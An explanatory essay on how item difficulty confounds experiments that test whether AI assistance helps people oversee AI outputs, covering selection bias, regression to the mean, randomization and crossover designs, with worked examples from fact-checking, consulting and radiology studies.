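# Task difficulty confounds in studies of whether AI assistance improves oversight

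## What these studies compare and how task difficulty distorts the comparison

Oversight of an AI system means judging whether its output or behaviour is correct and acceptable. People do this when they rate a chatbot's answers, check a code change written by an AI or verify the facts in a generated text. Developers use these judgements to train and evaluate AI systems. Oversight gets harder as the systems improve, because the human reviewer may know less about the matter than the system does. "Scalable oversight" usually refers to methods meant to keep oversight reliable when the AI is more capable than its overseers at the task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also refer to the number of outputs to check.

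Many of the proposed methods give the reviewer an AI assistant, which might look up evidence, criticise the output or argue for one answer. To test whether this helps, researchers usually take a set of items to judge that already have trusted labels from experts or an answer key. Reviewers judge some items with the assistant available (the assisted condition) and others without it (the unassisted condition). The researchers then score both sets of judgements against the labels and calculate the difference in accuracy.

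The change in human performance caused by access to AI is often called uplift, and studies that measure it are called "human uplift studies". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies. They call the term a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly objects that the word implies a gain, although the effect can be negative or zero.

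The subtraction measures uplift only if the items on its two sides are equally difficult, meaning that unassisted reviewers are equally likely to get them wrong. The AI's chance of getting an item wrong can differ from that of unassisted reviewers, so it is not part of this definition of difficulty.

### Sandwiching and the two baselines

Research on scalable oversight concerns AI systems that outperform their overseers, yet somebody has to know the right answers to score the experiment. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who return only at the end to score the result. A reader commenting on Cotra's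 post suggested that projects not yet able to do all this could simply check whether people supervise better with a given tool than without it. Much of the later literature makes that comparison.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that was often wrong, and existing answer keys stood in for the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The other used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story.

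| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Comparing a result like this with the performance of unassisted people shows whether the assistant helped the reviewers, while comparing it with the AI-alone baseline, the accuracy reached by accepting the AI's answer every time, shows whether the reviewers added anything. Assisted reviewers can easily do better than unassisted people but worse than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that oversight methods need testing against simple deference to the model. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average,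 than the better of the two working alone.

Bowman and colleagues' participants beat both baselines, but doing so takes less skill than it might seem. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on MMLU may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses at the rest, scoring 55% alone. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the reviewer knows the answer. If the reviewer defers to the model instead of guessing, they score 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%, without ever catching the model in an error. This is close to the MMLU results.

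Both baselines also depend on the items. An AI-alone figure from one set of questions is no standard for reviewers who worked on another.

### Two outcomes for every item

Statisticians define the effect of assistance on an item as the difference between two potential outcomes: the judgement a reviewer would reach with the assistant and the judgement the same reviewer would reach without it. Only one of these ever happens. The other is a counterfactual, which *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, describes as "an alternative history created only in our minds". A study therefore cannot observe the effect on a single item. It can estimate an average effect, but only by using outcomes from other items in place of the missing ones.

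Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out potential outcomes for decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. They point out that researchers can also run the algorithm on the unassisted items without showing its recommendations, so that the AI's answer is known for both groups. They add that a reviewer who has worked with the assistant for a week may judge differently without it than a reviewer who has never had it, so "unassisted" can mean more than one thing. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 took any account of such changes.

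Leaving that aside, suppose reviewers used the assistant on some items and not on others. The difference a study observes is

observed difference = (accuracy on the assisted items) − (accuracy on the other items).

Now add and subtract the quantity nobody saw, the accuracy that reviewers would have had on the assisted items if they had worked unassisted. Rearranging gives

observed difference = (effect of assistance on the assisted items) + (unassisted accuracy those items would have had − unassisted accuracy of the other items).

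The first term is the quantity the study is meant to estimate. The second is selection bias, the part of the observed difference that comes from which items ended up in each condition. *Selection Problem*, a chapter from an online guide to data analysis, gives the same identity in general form, with "treated" and "untreated" groups in place of items. The identity holds exactly, whatever the reasons for the selection. But the second term contains an unobserved quantity, so researchers cannot determine the size of the bias, or even its sign, from accuracy data alone.

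### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, unassisted reviewers are right on 90% of the 600 easy items and 50% of the 400 hard ones. If they reviewed the whole set without assistance, their accuracy would be 74%.

In the first case, the assistant changes no judgements. Reviewers use it on 80% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, perhaps because it opens quickly on short texts. In the second case, the assistant adds 5 percentage points on every kind of item, but reviewers use it mainly when they are stuck, so they use it on 20% of the easy items and 80% of the hard ones.

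| | Assisted items (easy + hard) | Assisted accuracy | Unassisted items (easy + hard) | Unassisted accuracy | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance does nothing | 480 + 80 | 84.3% | 120 + 320 | 60.9% | +23.4 points |
| Assistance adds 5 points | 120 + 320 | 65.9% | 480 + 80 | 84.3% | −18.4 points |

The useless assistant appears to add 23.4 points, and the helpful one appears to subtract 18.4. For the helpful assistant, the identity splits the result into a true effect of +5 and a selection bias of 60.9 − 84.3, or −23.4. A larger study with items in the same proportions would be just as wrong, and its narrower margin of error would make the estimate look more trustworthy.

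Knowing which items were easy and which were hard would solve the problem here. On the easy items, reviewers score 90% with or without the useless assistant, and 95% with the helpful one against 90% without it. Real items are not labeled by difficulty, and if reviewers rate difficulty after working with the assistant, their ratings may reflect the help they had.

### How the difficulty becomes unequal

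In the example, people chose when to use the tool, as radiologists did in one large study of AI in mammography screening. This choice can bias the comparison even if they don't base it on difficulty. Reviewers may use the assistant more when they are tired, in a hurry or unfamiliar with a subject, and the bias arises if these circumstances tend to coincide with harder items. Its direction isn't obvious in advance, because people may save the tool for hard cases or trust it only with routine ones.

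Difficulty can also become unequal when tasks go missing from a study. In some trials, for example, software developers held back work they did not want to do without AI. Withholding a task before it is assigned to a condition affects both conditions equally, so the comparison stays fair but covers a different set of tasks. Losing tasks or people after assignment (attrition) is a bigger threat to the comparison, because one condition may lose more of the hard tasks than the other.

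The direction of this bias is easy to get wrong. If the unassisted participants who struggle most drop out of a study, then by the identity the apparent effect of AI should be too small, because the unassisted participants who remain are more skilled, which raises their group's accuracy and shrinks the difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this example as a case where the apparent effect is too large.

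Sometimes the AI system selects which items people review. Jain and colleagues studied the checking of factual claims in 1,918 AI-written sentences. A second AI rated every sentence, and people were needed only for the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280, individual reviewers who saw the search results and evidence the AI had gathered were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted reviewers, a gain of 4.0 points. But unassisted reviewers in an earlier round had scored 75.1% on all 1,918 sentences. Comparing the assisted figure with that one would wrongly suggest that assistance lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The 5.8-point gap between the two unassisted figures accounts for the reversal. That gap is only a rough measure of difficulty, since the rounds took place at different times and reviewers' skill may have changed. Jain and colleagues could make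 the correct comparison because they ran a new unassisted group alongside the assisted ones.

The AI-alone baseline changes even more. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 that the reviewers judged. Assisted reviewers look clearly better than the AI on those 280, but far worse if their accuracy is compared with the AI's 87.7% on all the sentences.

Random assignment removes the selection term in expectation. If a coin toss decides which items get assistance, difficulty doesn't influence the decision, so the assisted and unassisted items have the same expected unassisted accuracy. They can still differ by chance. Bowman and colleagues gave participants separate random samples of 100 questions for the two conditions, so one sample may have been somewhat harder. The standard error from this source would be at most about 7 points, in the extreme case where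 every question is one that all participants get right or all get wrong. The observed gains were 18 points on MMLU and 28 on the timed reading test, so chance differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain all of either gain, though they could have affected the size of both.

### Confounding and effect modification

So far difficulty has been a confounder, meaning it affects both whether assistance is used and how well the work turns out, which makes the estimated effect of assistance wrong. Difficulty can also be an effect modifier, meaning it changes how much assistance helps. In that case, even a correct estimate holds only for a particular mix of items.

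Suppose the assistant adds nothing on the easy items in the example, where there is little room for improvement, and 10 points on the hard ones. Apart from chance, a randomized study of the 600 easy and 400 hard items would find an average gain of 4 points, while one with 200 easy and 800 hard items would find a gain of 8. Both results would be correct, and more careful randomization would not remove the difference. The items in an oversight experiment are part of the population under study. Hernán and Robins (2020), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, hold that there is no such thing as *the* causal effect of a treatment, because the effect depends on the population studied.

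For oversight, the most important influence on the effect of assistance is probably whether the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 items where the AI was correct and by 5.3 points (not statistically significant) on the 76 where it was wrong. The average gain across all items is about 10 points, but it would be about 16 if the AI had been right on 90% of items and the two effects had stayed the same. However, the reported p-values imply a standard error of perhaps 7 or 8 points for the 12-point gap between the two effects, so the gap could be partly or wholly noise.

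Jain and colleagues found a sharper contrast among reviewers who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together. These reviewers did much better than unassisted reviewers on sentences the AI had rated correctly, and significantly worse on sentences it had rated incorrectly. The second result is over-reliance, which means doing worse with assistance than without it on items the AI gets wrong. The assistant influenced reviewers' judgments, but the gains and losses combined to give no significant improvement over the 280 sentences. The average effect could well have been positive on a set where the AI was right more often.

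The same property can both confound a comparison and modify the effect being measured. The assistant in the earlier example adds 10 points on hard items only. If reviewers use it on 20% of the easy items and 80% of the hard ones, its average effect on the items where they used it is 7.3 points, while the average effect of giving assistance on all 1,000 items would be 4. Removing the selection bias from the observed difference gives 7.3, and getting to 4 takes a further correction for the different mix of easy and hard items. *Unconfoundedness*, another chapter of *The Mixtape*, counts this gap as a separate bias when the goal is to estimate the average effect over all items. A team needs the effect on the assisted items to judge whether its reviewers benefit from the tool as they now use it, and the average over all items to decide whether to switch it on for every item.

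## Choosing the items and measuring their difficulty beforehand

Because the effect of assistance depends on the items, researchers have to decide before collecting any items which ones their result should apply to. A company that wants to know whether an assistant helps its staff check customer-service answers needs a random sample of those answers. A laboratory interested in problems that defeat unaided reviewers may reasonably want only hard ones.

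How a study excludes items matters as much as where it gets them. Jain and colleagues drew their sentences from real conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot, then discarded any that at least one of three trained fact-checkers had marked as not needing assessment. Their results therefore cover sentences that plainly make a factual claim, whereas in ordinary use reviewers would also have to decide whether a sentence makes one.

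Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out how the mix of items affects comparisons between AI models, and the algebra carries over to assisted and unassisted reviewers. Put each of *n* items on a scale *z* from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and let Δ(*z*) be the effect of assistance at difficulty *z*. The study then reports

average effect = [Δ(*z*₁) + Δ(*z*₂) + … + Δ(*z*ₙ)] / *n*.

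Every item counts equally, so if most items are easy, the average effect mostly reflects the effect on easy items. Sun and colleagues also bound the resulting error. If Δ never changes faster than *L* per unit of difficulty, the average is wrong by at most *L* times the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the intended population. For example, if the effect changes by at most 20 points per unit and the average distance is 0.1, the error is at most 2 points.

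One paper examined 25 AI benchmarks and found that 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even spread of difficulty. It recommends an even spread only when nobody knows which difficulties matter. An oversight study can usually do better by sampling the work reviewers will face.

The number of items also limits how far a result generalises, however many people take part. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people each did one of three tasks, either alone or with AI advice. One task was a set of 20 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. People with AI advice beat both unassisted people and the AI alone on those 20 questions. But when Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from all such questions, the advantage over the better of the two was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9, which includes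 zero. The advantage remained on the other two tasks, which had 50 items each.

### Ways of measuring difficulty

Researchers should record difficulty before they assign items to conditions, because later measurements may include the effect of the assistant. For example, every form of AI help that Jain and colleagues tried made reviewers slower, so ranking items by time spent would have made the assisted ones look harder.

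The most direct measure is the accuracy of a separate pool of unassisted reviewers. Educational testing has long worked this way: *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes the traditional practice of giving questions to large groups of real test-takers before using them. If different reviewers see different items, an item may look easy only because strong reviewers happened to get it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating ability and difficulty together. In its simplest form,

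chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The main drawback is that each item needs many reviewers. If reviewers get an item right 70% of the time, an estimate from five of them has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and halving that takes about 20 reviewers. Both Jain and colleagues and Riedl and Weidmann had roughly five answers per item from unassisted people, which is enough to compare large groups of items but not to sort individual ones reliably. The people used to measure difficulty should also resemble the reviewers in the main study, since a sentence that is too hard for a novice may be easy for a trained fact-checker.

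Having AI models take the test in place of people would save money but may give inaccurate estimates of difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the items' order of difficulty can be much the same for models as for people, but that the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests. It cites a study of a 1,031-item national test in Brazil in which ten models systematically underestimated the items' difficulty.

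AI confidence is easy to measure for every item. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and defined confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. On their data, higher confidence went with higher accuracy. This may not hold for other systems, and Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) caution in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that a single model's confidence can be a poor measure of its abilities. Even when it is accurate, confidence measures difficulty for the AI, so researchers have to establish separately how it relates to difficulty for people.

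When only one person will ever do each task, as is common in software work, researchers may be unable to have spare reviewers try the items first. Someone who knows the work can instead estimate how long each item would take without AI. This estimate is useful if the study measures time. It predicts errors less well, because a long check can be simple, while a reviewer can miss a subtle mistake in a quick one. The estimator should not know which items will get assistance.

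Surface features such as length are easy to measure, but their relation to difficulty changes from one set of items to the next. Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of models to estimate how hard questions were for AI. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.56), but easier in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions (−0.28). School grade and expert ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to difficulty for AI, if at all. Such features may still predict difficulty for people, but a researcher who wants to use one should first check it against a sample of unassisted answers.

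### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the AI

People and AI only partly struggle with the same items, so a single difficulty scale is not enough. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for 2,000 mathematics problems with estimates based on 35 models' answers and found a correlation of 0.34. Riedl and Weidmann measured difficulty for both people and AI on 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, running each of two models 50 times on every question. The harder a question was for people, the less likely the models were to get it right, with correlations of −0.40 for GPT-4o and −0.58 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Difficulty for people therefore accounts for about a sixth of the variation in GPT-4o's performance and about a third in Llama's.

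Difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI models may be even less closely related when the task is to judge somebody's work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) looked at the scoring of schoolchildren's short written answers and found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on an item and how well AI models scored it. It calls the two kinds of difficulty "not interchangeable". However, agreement between graders is only a rough substitute for accuracy, since graders can make the same mistake.

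Both measurements matter because an assistant could, for example, help most on items that are hard for people and do harm wherever the AI is wrong.

| | Unassisted accuracy | Effect where the AI is right | Effect where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 90% | +5 points | −15 points |
| Hard for people | 50% | +25 points | −10 points |

Two hypothetical sets, A and B, each have 100 easy and 100 hard items. The AI is right on 90 of the easy items in both sets. It is right on 80 of the hard items in set A and 40 in set B.

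Set A: (90 × 5 − 10 × 15 + 80 × 25 − 20 × 10) / 200 = +10.5 points

Set B: (90 × 5 − 10 × 15 + 40 × 25 − 60 × 10) / 200 = +3.5 points

Unassisted reviewers score 70% on both sets, so a researcher who measured only how hard the items are for people would think the sets equivalent and could not explain the threefold difference in uplift.

On the LSAT questions, AI advice raised accuracy by 24.7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 14.2 points where it was wrong. The AI was right on 65% of the questions, so the average gain was about 11 points. If both effects stayed the same, there would be no average gain on a set of questions where the AI was right about 37% of the time. The effects would probably change somewhat, though, because people who noticed so many errors might trust the advice less.

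With both measurements, researchers can describe their items properly and can also balance the two kinds of difficulty when assigning items to conditions.

### Fact-checking where the AI was unsure

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, chose their items by how difficult they were for the AI. Their fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On all 1,918 sentences, it scored 87.7%, compared with 75.1% for the unassisted reviewers of the first wave, 475 people recruited online.

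The 280 low-confidence sentences came from a search for a way to divide the work, with the AI's verdict standing when its confidence was above 62% and people deciding the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, and the combined system reached 89.3% on the whole set. The 71.3% appears to be the accuracy of majority votes, since only a figure of about that size produces the combined 89.3%. Majority votes on all the sentences were right 80.6% of the time. Compared with the whole set, accuracy on the 280 was therefore about 9 points lower for people and about 27 points lower for the AI, so the sentences that were hard for the AI were also harder for people, but by much less.

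For the second wave, the researchers divided reviewers into ten groups. One worked unassisted. Another saw only the AI's search results, and a third saw these together with the evidence the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last saw a "debate", which consisted of two AI-generated arguments for opposite verdicts.

Only the search results with selected evidence significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, to 73.3%. The 4-point gain given earlier uses the main chart's caption, which lists the unassisted group's accuracy as 69.3%. But the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, and only that figure fits the separate accuracies reported for sentences the AI got right and wrong, so the gain was more likely 6 points. Statistical support for the gain is still modest, because its p-value of 0.023 is the lowest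 of nine comparisons with the unassisted group and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers offered bonuses for accuracy, participants again scored higher with evidence, 72.4% to 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

The harm from showing the AI's conclusions is better established. The over-reliance described earlier appeared whenever reviewers saw the AI's judgment with its reasoning, its confidence or both. Reviewers who saw evidence, reasoning and judgments but no confidence score were right on 86% of the sentences where the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted reviewers. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on about 45% of the sentences where the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unassisted reviewers. Showing reviewers only the evidence did not cause this drop.

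All ten groups worked from the same set of sentences, so item difficulty should not explain the differences in their results, but differences between the reviewers might. Jain and colleagues report that no reviewer belonged to two groups and that people from the first wave were spread evenly across the groups, but they do not describe the allocation as random. With only about 72 people in each group, a few unusually careful reviewers could have shifted the results.

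Practice complicates the study's main comparison. The combined system reached 91.3% when reviewers had the AI's evidence and 89.3% when they had no help, which Jain and colleagues present as a gain from assistance. But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, and the assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers equalised the number of ratings per sentence but could not control for this difference in experience. They acknowledge in their discussion that practice could be another reason for the high accuracy in the later round.

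A third wave suggests that practice mattered considerably. Unassisted reviewers now scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. The combined system reached 90.3% without assistance, an increase equal to half of the apparent two-point gain, and adding the evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Showing the AI's full output, including its judgments and confidence, significantly lowered individual reviewers' scores, to 70.0%. The same sentences had become easier for these reviewers, so a difficulty measure taken from beginners would have been out of date.

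### Consultants at the jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case of an effect that changes sign with the task. The researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, and they again tested the AI's ability beforehand. Their "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do, and two tasks that look equally difficult to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. They designed two sets of work to be of comparable complexity and tested them on GPT-4 until one lay inside the frontier and the other outside. They then randomly assigned consultants to a set of work and to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with brief training in using it.

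The work inside the frontier was 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of them, worked about 25% faster and received quality ratings more than 30% higher. The task outside the frontier was a business case with one correct recommendation. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had the training. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026) explains that the AI handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interview notes, and that consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

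Measuring how hard the case was for people would not have predicted this loss, since most unassisted consultants solved it. We can't infer much from the size of the loss about consulting work in general. It comes from a single task, which the researchers picked because the AI failed at it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *centaurs and cyborgs*, on the blog One Useful Thing, that they had trouble finding such a task and settled on one that exploited the AI's blind spots to produce a wrong but convincing answer. The experiment shows that harm is possible, but not how often consultants would encounter it. We also can't average the two results into one effect, because one is a quality rating and the other is a rate of correct answers. The frontier has moved a long way since GPT-4, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected, so items need testing against the model that reviewers will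 use.

The choice of outcome measure also mattered. Graders who did not know the correct recommendation rated the AI-assisted answers as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones. If the study had used only those ratings, GPT-4 would have appeared helpful on a task where it hurt performance.

### Selecting items on past performance

Choosing items because somebody failed them creates a problem even if the assistant does nothing. Take 100 easy items, which unassisted reviewers get right 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which they get right 50% of the time. On average, one reviewer fails 10 of the easy items and 50 of the hard ones. A researcher who wants difficult material keeps those 60 and gives them to a second reviewer, also unassisted, who can be expected to get

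(10 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5) / 60 = 34 / 60 = 56.7%

of them right. The first reviewer scored zero on the same items. If the second had used a worthless assistant, it would seem to have rescued more than half of the failures.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A failure is partly a sign of a hard item and partly bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt. The 60 items are harder than the original 200, on which unassisted reviewers score 70%, but not nearly as hard as the first reviewer's zero suggests. The effect can also look like a decline, since the second reviewer would score 75.7% on the 140 items that the first got 100% right. Keeping only the about 26 items that both reviewers failed selects hard items more reliably, but a third reviewer would still get 51.5% of them right.

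The error is harder to spot when researchers use the same unassisted answers both to sort items by difficulty and as the baseline. Suppose every item has a true accuracy of 70% and five unassisted reviewers try each one. By chance, about 16% of the items will get two or fewer correct answers. These "hard" items will average 36% accuracy in the baseline and 70% with an assistant that has no effect, an apparent gain of 34 points. The items that all five reviewers got right will appear to drop 30 points, from 100% to 70%. A study could wrongly conclude that AI helps with hard items and hurts with easy ones.

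Riedl and Weidmann report that AI helped most on the questions that were hardest for people, but they measured difficulty from the same solo answers they used as their baseline. Their statistical model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which should remove much of the distortion caused by this overlap, but measuring difficulty with a separate pool of reviewers would have been a stronger safeguard.

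Selecting on the AI's failures has the same consequence for the AI-alone baseline. A model whose answers vary from run to run will get some of its failed items right on a second attempt, so its score on the selecting run understates what it can do. Jain and colleagues took a milder form of this risk when they chose their 62% cut-off using the same data on which they reported the combined accuracy, so the 89.3% is probably slightly too high. They name the lack of separate data for setting the cut-off as a key limitation. In new ratings from the second wave, unassisted individuals still scored 67.3% on those sentences, against 60.5% for the AI, so people's advantage there was not just an artefact of how the cut-off was chosen.

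Researchers can still select hard items if they use one set of answers to choose them and another to measure the baseline. In the example, they would give the 60 failed items to new reviewers, some assisted and some not, over the same period. If the assisted reviewers get 62% right and the unassisted reviewers get the expected 56.7%, the estimated gain is 5.3 percentage points.

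## Assigning items and reviewers to conditions at random

Once researchers have chosen their items, they can randomize which reviewers get the assistant, which items each reviewer judges with it, or which condition each reviewer works in first. The best choice depends mostly on how many reviewers the researchers can afford and how much the reviewers learn during the study.

### Randomizing reviewers

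In the simplest design, a coin toss decides which reviewers have the assistant for the whole study, and everyone judges the same items. Item difficulty therefore can't differ between the conditions, but reviewer skill can, and in a small study it often will.

Suppose reviewers' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

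2 × 10² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 5² ≈ 63 reviewers in each group,

even if each of them judges so many items that luck plays no part in their individual scores. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, which is 55 per group when split in two. Expert reviewers make the problem worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. At market rates, they concluded, a comparison between separate groups of people was impractical unless the effect was very large.

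With separate groups, unassisted reviewers never work with the assistant, so they can't learn from it. That makes this the right design when reviewers need days or weeks to adapt to a tool, or when researchers can't switch it on and off for single items.

The main risks of random assignment come from contact between the groups. Assisted reviewers may pass on what they have learned (spillover), for example by sharing an AI-written checklist with unassisted colleagues. Unassisted reviewers may also use AI themselves (contamination). One practitioner pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug, whereas cheating is much easier in a study of chatbots. Both problems usually shrink the measured effect. Unassisted reviewers who know that others have the assistant may also lose heart, which would inflate the measured effect, or try harder, which would shrink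 it.

If reviewers work in teams, researchers can assign whole teams to a condition. This keeps spillover within a condition but reduces precision, because teammates tend to perform alike. With teams of *m* people and a correlation of *ρ* between teammates' scores, the variance of the result is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 200 reviewers provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

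### Randomizing items within reviewers

A study with few reviewers can compare each reviewer's performance with and without the assistant. Each reviewer judges some items in each condition and never sees the same item twice, so a strong reviewer raises the scores in both conditions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomized individual programming tasks this way in its trials with software developers.

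*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* describes a design in which 107 radiologists each read 60 X-ray cases randomly selected from 324. Each radiologist read 15 cases in each of four conditions, with or without AI and with or without the patient's clinical history, and went through the conditions in random order.

With only fifteen cases per condition, one radiologist's assisted cases could easily be harder than the unassisted ones. If half of all cases were hard and radiologists scored 40 points lower on them, chance differences in difficulty would typically shift one radiologist's result by about 7 points. But each radiologist had a separate random draw, so the typical shift in the average across all 107 radiologists is only about 0.7 points.

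The weakness of this design is that each reviewer works in both conditions. Reviewers may learn a way of checking claims from the assistant and then use it on the unassisted items, which makes the assistant look less useful than it is. They may also improve with practice, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers seem to have done, so the order of the conditions has to be random too. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that order affected the quality of diagnoses, but their radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. Order therefore needs more care in a study that measures time than in one that measures only accuracy.

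This design is a good default for oversight experiments with short items and an assistant that researchers can turn on and off. It is a poor choice if reviewers need only a few assisted items to learn what the assistant can teach them.

### Chance differences in difficulty and how to remove them

Random assignment balances difficulty only on average, and in a small study the chance imbalance can be large.

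Take 40 items, of which 20 are hard, and deal 20 at random to each condition. When half the items are hard and the conditions are equal in size, the difference between the two shares of hard items has a standard deviation of

1 / √(number of items − 1) = 1 / √39 = 0.16,

or 16 percentage points. If reviewers score 40 points lower on hard items, the result moves by 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 points. That is larger than many of the effects such studies look for. In about a third of these studies, one condition would get at least 12 of the hard items and the other at most 8, and a useless assistant would appear to help or harm by 8 points or more. With 400 items, the typical error falls to 2 points.

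Adding reviewers does not reduce this error if they all see the same 20 items with the assistant. If each reviewer gets a new random split of the items, the typical error with 25 reviewers falls from 6.4 points to 1.3.

Stratifying by difficulty ensures that both conditions have the same share of hard items. The researcher lists the hard and easy items separately and randomly assigns half of each list to each condition. With 20 hard and 20 easy items, each condition always gets 10 of each. Difficulty can still differ between conditions by chance, because items within each list vary. With a finer measure of difficulty, the researcher can reduce this difference by sorting the items, pairing neighbours and tossing a coin to decide which item in each pair goes to which condition.

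How hard an item is for people is only loosely related to how hard it is for the AI, so an oversight study should stratify on both. Crossing "easy or hard for people" with "AI right or wrong" gives four lists of items. The analysis should also include the strata. Otherwise the standard error will include variation from imbalances between conditions that the design has ruled out, and the margin of error will be too wide.

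Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, stratified their items in this way. They studied double reading, in which a second radiologist reviews the first reader's opinion of a mammogram. Four second readers each reviewed images of the same 220 women. For each reader and woman, the researchers randomized whether the first opinion came from an AI or a radiologist and, separately, whether the second reader was told which. They balanced these assignments within groups defined by breast density and cancer status. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI's opinion and 85.0% after a radiologist's. Cancer and dense tissue cannot explain this gap, because each was nearly equally common in both conditions. However, the study compared two sources of a first opinion, so it does not measure the effect of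 having AI help versus having none.

Another of their results shows how difficulty can differ between conditions even after careful randomization. Second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from the AI as one from a radiologist, which Sossavi and colleagues interpret as greater scrutiny of AI. But the study randomized only the source of each opinion, and the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. If the AI made more of the easily spotted mistakes, readers would overturn it more often even if they were no more suspicious of it.

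### Judging every item twice

In a crossover, each reviewer judges every item both with and without the assistant. This cancels out differences in item difficulty and reviewer skill, so it needs the fewest people and items. However, reviewers have already seen each item when they judge it the second time. A washout period, a break of several weeks between the two readings, gives them time to forget individual items but does not make them forget skills they have picked up.

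Let *τ* be the effect of the assistant and *π* the improvement from going through the items a second time. The measured difference, assisted minus unassisted, is then

*τ* + *π* for reviewers who start without the assistant, and

*τ* − *π* for reviewers who start with it.

If half the reviewers start with the assistant and half start without it (counterbalancing), the average estimate is the true effect, *τ*. If the true effect is 3 points and practice adds 4, the estimate is 7 points when everyone starts without the assistant, −1 when everyone starts with it, and 3 when the order is counterbalanced. Counterbalancing does not cancel the practice effect if people learn more from an assisted first round than from an unassisted one. If starting with the assistant adds another 2 points to later unassisted work, the counterbalanced estimate drops to 2.

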